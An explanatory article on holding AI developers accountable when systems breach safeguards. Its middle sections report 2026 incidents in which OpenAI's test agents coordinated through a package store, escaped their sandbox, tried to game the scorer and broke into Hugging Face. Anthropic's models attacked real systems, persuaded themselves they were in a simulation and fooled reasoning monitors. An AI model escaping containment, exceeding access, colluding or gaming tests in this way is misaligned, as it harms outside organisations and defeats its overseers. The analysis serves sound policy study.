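# Accountability of AI developers when AI systems breach safeguards

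## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

In technology law and policy, the accountability of AI developers concerns whom developers must answer to when their AI systems get past the limits on the systems' behaviour, and what consequences the developers can face. A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to test and release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Their most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, often work as AI agents, carrying out long tasks by using software tools, for example to run code or log in to a website. Interest in developers' accountability grew sharply after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models.

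### Actor and forum

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything that sounds like good conduct. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wanted a way to establish whether the European Union's officials and agencies answered to anybody, so he defined the term narrowly. AI researchers have since widely adopted his definition, according to *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024).

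Accountability, on this definition, is a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. In practice, the actor first explains what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then tests whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally approves or condemns the conduct.

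Scholars dispute whether the last element, the possibility of sanctions, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, debate and a verdict are enough. Bovens disagrees because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still obtain redress, and because having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is already a negative consequence.

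A forum also needs standards to judge by. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), lists standards as a separate element of accountability, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications. An AI developer could answer every question about how it isolated a test and still escape judgment if nobody had settled what counts as adequate isolation.

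### Transparency, blame and liability

Accountability is easily confused with transparency, moral responsibility and legal liability. Suppose that an agent gets into a hospital's appointment system while its developer is testing it. The developer is accountable if, for instance, a regulator can demand an explanation, challenge it, reach a verdict and then order changes or a fine. The developer is transparent if it publishes a technical account of the event, which anyone can read but no particular body has the job of questioning. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. An engineer who saw an alarm and let the test continue may deserve it, whether or not anybody ever asks. Legal liability would oblige the developer to bear a legal consequence, typically paying for the hospital's losses. Some liability rules require proof of carelessness or of a defective product, while strict liability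 does not.

These ideas overlap, and writers distinguish them differently. A lawsuit over the hospital's losses would be a form of accountability, since a court hears the company's explanation, questions it and rules. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* treats liability as part of accountability, whereas *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the OECD's AI principles, describes accountability, responsibility and liability as closely related but different. The distinction is clearest for transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary for accountability because a forum needs information, but insufficient because publishing information does not by itself lead a specific forum to scrutinise it.

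Blame and accountability are harder to separate. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that anyone blameworthy for a harm is almost always a proper actor to call to account, and that anyone harmed by blameworthy action almost always deserves a place in the forum. But society may also designate a blameless actor as accountable, because that actor has the money to pay, the knowledge to explain or a senior position in the organisation. The paper uses Bovens's definition to identify four things that any working arrangement has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

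### Why the actor is an organisation

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds that today's AI too often fails the definition of accountability because people cannot question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, expect that sufficiently autonomous agents will also need to be held accountable, much as human users are. For now, though, treating the agent that entered the hospital's system as the actor mostly leaves the forum with nobody to question. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, raise this problem in the Hugging Face case, arguing that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the people who set its goals and limits. Their point holds even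 if nobody foresaw what the agents would do, because a company can still have to explain why an agent's route was open.

A company, however, consists of many people. Researchers design a test, security staff judge an alert, managers set the deadline, and an outsider can seldom tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account. It can hold the person at the top to account for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the entire organisation, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate. Holding the organisation to account has a practical advantage, because the forum can begin without first identifying the right individuals. For this reason,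 accountability for AI also usually starts with the developer as an organisation, and personal penalties may be added.

### Safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure for keeping an AI system within set limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures that reduce risk by the level at which they work: the data, the model, the system around the model, and the wider ecosystem. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. It might also surround the model with a filter that blocks harmful answers, an isolated test environment with no internet access, and a monitor that alerts staff to suspicious activity. At the ecosystem level, companies might warn one another of newly found weaknesses. An internal rule about who may restart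 a test after an alarm is an organisational safeguard.

A developer may apply very different safeguards to the same model depending on who is using it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe how developers give outside customers a version with refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions, while staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Staff may also let a model write to experimental code or launch training runs. The versions with the fewest restrictions therefore tend to run inside the company, where they are hardest for outsiders to observe.

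Safeguards can fail in three ways. First, the system may act outside its limits without being asked to, as when an agent with a narrow testing task finds a password and uses it on a stranger's server. Second, a person may talk or trick the system past its limits, which is known as jailbreaking. For example, someone might persuade a chatbot to give forbidden instructions by presenting the request as fiction. Third, the product may work as its makers built it and still harm the user. Percy and d'Avila Garcez cite a close parallel from social media, a recent ruling against Meta and YouTube for building addictive platforms that harmed a young person's mental health. An AI companion that keeps a lonely user talking through the night, as designed, could raise the same issue.

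Only the first two cases are strictly safeguard breaches, in which a system acts beyond a limit that its safeguards should have enforced. The companion crosses no limit, so any fault lies in the limits the developer set or failed to set.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a different classification. It separates misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system takes actions that it "knows" its developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where it causes harm without "realising" it. A fourth category covers harms that arise from the interaction of many agents, with no single one at fault. These distinctions help engineers, because a remedy for mistakes may not work against misalignment. They are less useful to a forum, because an investigator may never establish whether an agent entered the hospital's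 system through misalignment or by mistake, and the intrusion is the same for the hospital in either case. Both therefore count here as a system acting outside its limits.

### Oversight failure

An oversight failure occurs when people or monitoring tools fail to notice a safeguard breach, or when people notice it and do not act. Staff may let an agent keep running after an alarm, leave a jailbreaker's account open after a filter has flagged it, or never read the complaints about a companion app. An oversight failure is separate from the failures above but can accompany any of them. A breach can also happen without one, if the monitor catches the agent within a minute and an employee shuts it down. The forum will want the developer to explain why the limit did not hold and, if oversight also failed, who saw what and why they carried on. Both questions arose at OpenAI, where, according to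 Nguyen and colleagues, staff had seen warning signs weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Developers can miss warning signs for reasons other than carelessness. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that these signs tend to reach different teams as different problems. A researcher reading a transcript notices odd model behaviour, a security tool flags suspicious use of a password, and an engineer sees a service malfunction. Each team may handle its part sensibly while nobody with the authority to stop the work sees the whole problem. Hiring more reviewers does not fix this unless their findings are combined in a single decision about whether to continue. Singh also draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that engineers and managers came to accept technical problems by repeatedly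 judging the risk manageable, with each decision to proceed becoming a reason for the next.

### The parties

A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* illustrates the difference between a developer and a deployer with a company that develops a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it (EU law calls the developer a "provider"). NTIA, a US government agency, notes in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that a deployer becomes a developer too if it trains a model further for its own purposes. One company can also have several roles at once, as OpenAI did when it both built the agents that reached Hugging Face and ran the test they were in.

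The user is the person who gives the system instructions. Outside evaluators test models, audit a developer's claims or examine an incident afterwards, as METR, a nonprofit research organisation, did in the Hugging Face case. The injured third party, like the hospital in the example, has suffered harm but is not a customer of the system and so never agreed to any terms of use. The regulator is a public body, such as the European Commission's AI Office, with legal powers over the others.

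Developers, deployers and users are mostly actors in Bovens's sense, and regulators and courts are forums. Evaluators fall between the two. They question the developer but usually cannot impose anything on it, and someone should be able to question the quality of their own work. By Cooper and colleagues' argument, injured third parties have a strong moral claim to a place in the forum, but without a court or regulator behind them, they may be unable to compel an answer.

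### The stages at which a duty can attach

A law or contract can place a duty on one of these parties at any of the seven stages below. The first three are stages of a model's lifecycle, and the other four are stages of an incident, which may begin during any of the first three.

| Stage | What happens | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model from data and computing power | Write a safety plan before the main training run |
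| Internal testing | Staff measure what the model can do, often before any release | Keep the test cut off from outside systems |
| Release | Customers or the public gain access | Hold back a model that fails its safety tests |
| Detection | A person or a monitor notices a breach | Pass the alert to someone who can stop the system |
| Containment | Staff halt the system and close its access | Warn the organisations it has reached |
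| Investigation | The developer or an outsider establishes what happened | Preserve the records and answer questions |
| Compensation | The injured party seeks to recover its losses | Pay for the damage |

Accountability in Bovens's sense means that an actor answers for what it has done, but Bovens allows it a role in the early stages too. Actors who expect a forum's verdict adjust their conduct beforehand, and a forum can also require them to justify a plan before they carry it out. A safety plan therefore becomes part of an accountability relation once somebody can question it and act on the answer. NTIA reports that many respondents to its consultation wanted accountability to cover a system's whole life, partly because no one can identify every risk before release.

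The stage at which a developer's duties begin determines which events a rule covers. Rules for ordinary products usually take effect when the product reaches the market, and Kwon and Casper find the same assumption in much AI regulation. This suits harms that customers suffer. But if the duties begin at release and the agent enters the hospital's system during a test two months earlier, the developer has not broken the rule. Some models never go on sale, so the rule may never apply to them. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, by OpenAI's own account, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was a research model meant only for internal use.

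The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the European Commission's position that the duties on the most advanced models nevertheless run from the start of the main training run until retirement. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told her that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the Act as applying once a developer uses a system inside its own organisation, but not to the testing before that. On this reading, whether the Act applies depends on whether the developer was still testing the model or already using it, and a developer may be doing both at once.

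The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their breaches. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) contend that the exemption covers testing.

American lawmakers have set different limits. Two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, expressly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that both require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" in-house, but that neither defines the word. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code and model files from developers, but its ban on deploying a model in breach of the rules would apply only once the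 model left the developer's custody.

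## How safeguards failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into outsiders' computer systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment after staff had seen several warning signs. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that should have been closed, and the company did not notice for months.

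Most public knowledge of OpenAI's decisions, including who at the company knew what and when, comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, gives an outside view of the agents' conduct. But its terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

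### The test and its safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and bring back a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, which made it a possible way out of the sandboxes. Many agents also shared one login to it, so they could leave things there for one another.

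OpenAI had switched off its filters against dangerous hacking requests so that the test would measure what the models could really do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report, adds that the company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. These covered many of its training runs and most internal coding, but not the evaluations in question. OpenAI therefore had to rely mainly on the sandbox and ordinary network security.

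### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began in training, weeks before the test. OpenAI traces it to tasks that agents could not complete as assigned. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Agents in other sandboxes found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Others got online by a different route and created material on Hugging Face using its users' login tokens, which were exposed on the internet. Agents were therefore using other people's accounts more than six weeks before the July intrusion, although OpenAI has found no evidence that the two were connected.

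Around 26 May, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or anyone with the authority to stop the run, and it describes no decision. Nguyen and colleagues pieced together a 64-day timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. It starts with these observations, and they report that the team took no action to shut anything down.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool flagged a scan of the research network, and on-call staff traced it to the run. According to OpenAI, they worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. They then advised that the run did not need to stop. The report does not explain why they gave this advice or name anyone who could have rejected it. The run continued,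 and by 29 June the agents could execute their own commands inside Artifactory.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the June alert as "overridden" and date about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to that time. METR counted those agents and messages between 8 and 13 July, on a later message board. The staff on call in June may have been looking at something much smaller, which makes their advice easier to understand. Even so, they had identified agents communicating and moving through the network in ways the test did not allow, the two behaviours that made the July attack possible.

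### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised permanent user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that Artifactory had been compromised at administrator level, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had brought a rebuilt version online, blocked the known route to administrator rights and told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

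The people handling this incident clearly had the power to interrupt the agents' work. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart, but it says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet the on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the July alert, and another team had seen it in use in May. This information apparently never reached those who needed it, which fits Singh's account of warning signs scattered between teams. The responders seem to have treated the event as a software flaw they could patch. Had they known the history, they might have asked why agents kept attacking Artifactory and whether the agents would look for another flaw.

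OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that authority was also unclear. The company is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, thinks the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for decisions including the speed of the restart.

The repairs failed within a day of the restart. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents again had internet access through Artifactory.

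### The intrusion of 10 to 13 July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the internal research model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it caused most of the damage. Agents running on it set up a new message board on 8 July, and over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

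The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they had already worked out how to generate the correct flags without solving anything. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for details of how the scorer worked. METR considers this a stronger motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, had described the agents as looking for test solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, and the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

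On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. OpenAI says they went from the first such command to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the activity was out of scope or unethical. A few refused to take part, but most of those active on the message board joined in.

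The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and they collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, and its published software was clean. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never reached production. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to a 28 July update from OpenAI (2026). Two of those accounts served as a relay or storage for the attack.

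Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ. Hugging Face first said that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend", which fits 11 and 12 July. The company's later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". METR describes an attack that began on 11 July and wound down on the 12th, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons it could not establish. OpenAI records further activity on 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off access. Nguyen and colleagues count from the discovery of the credentials on 10 July, which makes four calendar days. Two and a half days is the best figure for the time spent inside Hugging Face's production systems, because the agents first obtained secrets from a server early on the 11th and lost access on the 13th.

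OpenAI's security staff could have stopped the tests during those days, but according to the company, they did not know anything was wrong. Hugging Face ended the intrusion after its own AI-assisted monitoring connected a series of suspicious signals.

### From Hugging Face's disclosure to the last checkpoint

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI's agents were still active and were now attacking the company's internal network.

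OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. While they were still investigating what the alert meant, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised it. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day, saying that its security team had found the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion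 and published a notice.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. On 23 July it reported that all work involving the research model's family had ended, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, staff found another checkpoint (a saved version) from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down. Nguyen and colleagues count nine weeks from the first observation to this final shutdown. OpenAI stopped the test that had produced the attack about eight weeks after the first observation.

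Details of the earlier warnings emerged slowly. OpenAI did not mention the restart, or what staff had seen in May and June, in its statement of 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. The technical report came out five weeks after the first statement.

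### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI's explanation has three parts. The first is that, in training, some agents had earned rewards after cheating or after probing systems they should not have touched, and both habits became more common as training went on. The test then gave persistent agents tasks that they could not finish. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

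Second, safeguards were missing. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software that accompany its public products. It also estimates that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors in light of it.

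The third part is how OpenAI's staff responded. The company's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The summary's wording is an admission of fault, and the evidence supports it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* similarly describes the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

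The technical report also describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is fair for the software flaws, since OpenAI could not have patched weaknesses in Artifactory that nobody had discovered, but it is less convincing for the agents' behaviour. By 7 July, different people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and take over the package store.

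OpenAI and METR disagree about whether the agents falsified records. Many agents aimed to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. METR found outputs that agents had successfully faked in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. All of these were in small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The disagreement matters because any later investigation depends on those logs. Neither organisation found much sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

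### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though it could not at first reach one of them, and published its findings on 30 July.

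In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, going well beyond its cybersecurity tests, and found no other incidents as serious.

| Model | What it did | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access to third parties' systems | Not yet analysed in depth |
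| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name, in four runs | Took credentials and user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software | 15 systems ran it; the model used credentials from one to enter a security firm's database | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
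| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. The models had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. The models ran without the filters that accompany Anthropic's public products, and Anthropic usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

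Anthropic's judgment of its models became harsher over six weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. By the end of August it blamed both operational failures and the models. In a full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July reading and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had said they believed. It now faulted them for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to cause harm to finish a task.

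The new conclusion is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even as the signs of a real target became clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, whose decision to stop had given Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original restraint may have been luck. Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems.

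Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, and no coordination between them. The assessment does not cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that had deliberately given it internet access.

### Cause, detection and disclosure compared

The technical causes were different. OpenAI had closed the direct route to the internet, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in the one service left open to them. Anthropic's models went through an open connection and then relied mostly on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's error was easier to prevent, because it or Irregular could have tested the connection before the first run.

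Both companies, though, had removed safeguards to measure what a model could do, and both relied on an environment that they had not secured well enough. In both cases, models met tasks that they could not complete in the intended way and looked for other ways. Neither company was watching the tests closely enough to intervene while a model was attacking an outsider.

OpenAI has more to explain about detection, because its staff received warnings before the harm occurred and let the work continue or resume. Anthropic has reported no comparable warnings, but it held the transcripts of the January incident for months without anyone noticing what was in them. The two affected organisations that it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI's failure became public, so its own incidents might have stayed hidden for longer if OpenAI's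 agents had been caught in June.

Both companies now plan to rely more on automated monitoring. But when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

Both companies disclosed what had happened soon after they knew. OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic did so six days after identifying its first three incidents. For those affected, the delay was longer. OpenAI's announcement came eight weeks after its staff first saw agents with disallowed internet access, and Anthropic's account of the January incident came about eight months after it happened. The first accounts were also incomplete. OpenAI added the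 missed warnings in August, and Anthropic's July disclosure left out the deleted records, which its September assessment mentioned.

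## Why developers should answer, and what falls to deployers, users and others

OpenAI and Anthropic both published explanations of their breaches. Making a developer also bear the consequences needs justification, as does deciding which breaches this should apply to, because the company may not have intended or even noticed what its system did. Lawyers, campaigners and scholars give four main reasons for holding the developer accountable first: it controls the system, knows most about it, profits from it, and can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

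### Control and knowledge

Eight days after OpenAI's first statement, Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) stressed that the developer had set the system's objectives and controlled its safeguards. That is hard to dispute for a breach in the company's own test, where OpenAI chose the tasks, switched off the filters and left Artifactory within the agents' reach. OpenAI could not dictate each step the agents took, but it decided whether to run them. The argument is weaker after release, because customers choose which tools and data a model can use.

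*AI Governance Roundtable #1*, by Norhashim, reports a discussion that the research programme AI Singapore held with people from industry, government and universities. Participants asked whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. If models are like steel, which differs little between suppliers, the firm that builds them into a product should answer for most of what goes wrong. But if a model's design strongly affects how the product behaves, the model's developer probably knows of flaws that nobody else can see, and should bear more of the liability. Frontier models fit the second description better. For instance, outsiders had no way of knowing that OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent.

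Yet developers can know little about what their systems are doing. The leaders of OpenAI's detection and response work did not know about the message board, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. A developer's advantage is that it holds the transcripts and can order a search of them, as Anthropic did. If developers were excused for what they did not know, they would have a reason not to search.

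### Profit and the cheapest cost avoider

The argument from profit is that whoever gains from a risky activity should also be responsible for the harm it causes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, used a version of this argument when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's complaint that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The complaint is persuasive because Hugging Face gained nothing from the test that damaged its systems. But profit is a poor test of who should be accountable, because deployers and users gain from AI too, and a university laboratory that made no money could run an equally dangerous test.

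The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost, regardless of who profited or was to blame. That party then has a reason to pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that a court applying this principle does not have to calculate which precautions were worth their cost, only decide which party was best placed to make that calculation and act on it.

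Suppose an agent that escaped from a test would do $1 million of damage to one of 1,000 companies, and nobody can tell in advance which one. The developer could prevent the escape by spending $100,000 on better isolation. Each company could protect itself for $5,000, but protecting all of them would cost $5 million. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though any single company's precaution costs less. In reality the difference would be smaller, because the companies' defences would also stop other attackers.

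Some of the precautions missing in 2026 were easy to take, such as checking Anthropic's test environment for an internet connection. Those affected could have taken easy precautions too. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left in a public dataset, and cancelling them would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI and other technology companies have signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority, and LASST's complaint alludes to the letter as an example of shifting the cost to others. Organisations do need better defences, but only OpenAI knew that it was about to launch tens of thousands of agents trained to find weaknesses.

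In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) suggests a similar criterion for AI, based on each actor's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Considering resources helps victims, but it could also make a rich developer pay for a poor user's crime.

### The responsibility gap

All of these reasons except profit assume that the developer could have done something about the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias challenged that assumption for machines that learn.

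Matthias argued that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, who is then responsible for what the machine does unless it fails to work as specified. In that case the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement does not work for a learning machine, because its behaviour comes partly from experience that neither of them supplied. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned the way a programmer reads code, and a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors. Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.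 Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. A user's prompt is only one influence on an agent, alongside the developer's instructions, the results of using its tools and messages from other agents. An agent could therefore commit a crime that neither the developer nor the user could have predicted.

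Matthias shows only that a developer may be unable to predict a particular action, but people often answer for creating a risk without knowing exactly how the harm will come about. He partly concedes this in a footnote about another of his examples, a self-adjusting lift that strands a passenger, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. A developer makes a comparable choice when it starts a test. This kind of behaviour was also not hard to foresee by July 2026. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

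Kolt also warns that if culpability determined who paid, companies could absolve themselves by pointing to their agents' autonomy, and those that controlled their agents least would have the best defence.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four and separate culpability from public accountability. A breach may leave nobody to blame while the company still owes the public an explanation. Matthias's argument still holds when a developer took every sensible precaution and something new happened anyway. Condemning the company would then be unjust, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread it.

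California has adopted a similar position in Civil Code § 1714.46 (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still present evidence about causation and about what it could have foreseen.

### Many hands and "rogue" agents

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a different explanation of why nobody seems responsible when computers cause harm. Her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* identified four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues apply to machine learning. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. The others are that developers dismiss bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25,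 a radiotherapy machine whose overdoses killed and injured patients in the 1980s.

The first three barriers are easy to find in the OpenAI case. Different teams each knew part of the story, OpenAI emphasised software flaws that nobody had discovered, and much of the public discussion was about agents going rogue. Matthias sees nobody in control, but Nissenbaum's account suggests that many people each had some control, and a forum can require the organisation to combine their partial accounts into a full one. This does not show that any of them was careless, since people who are each careful can still produce a disaster together.

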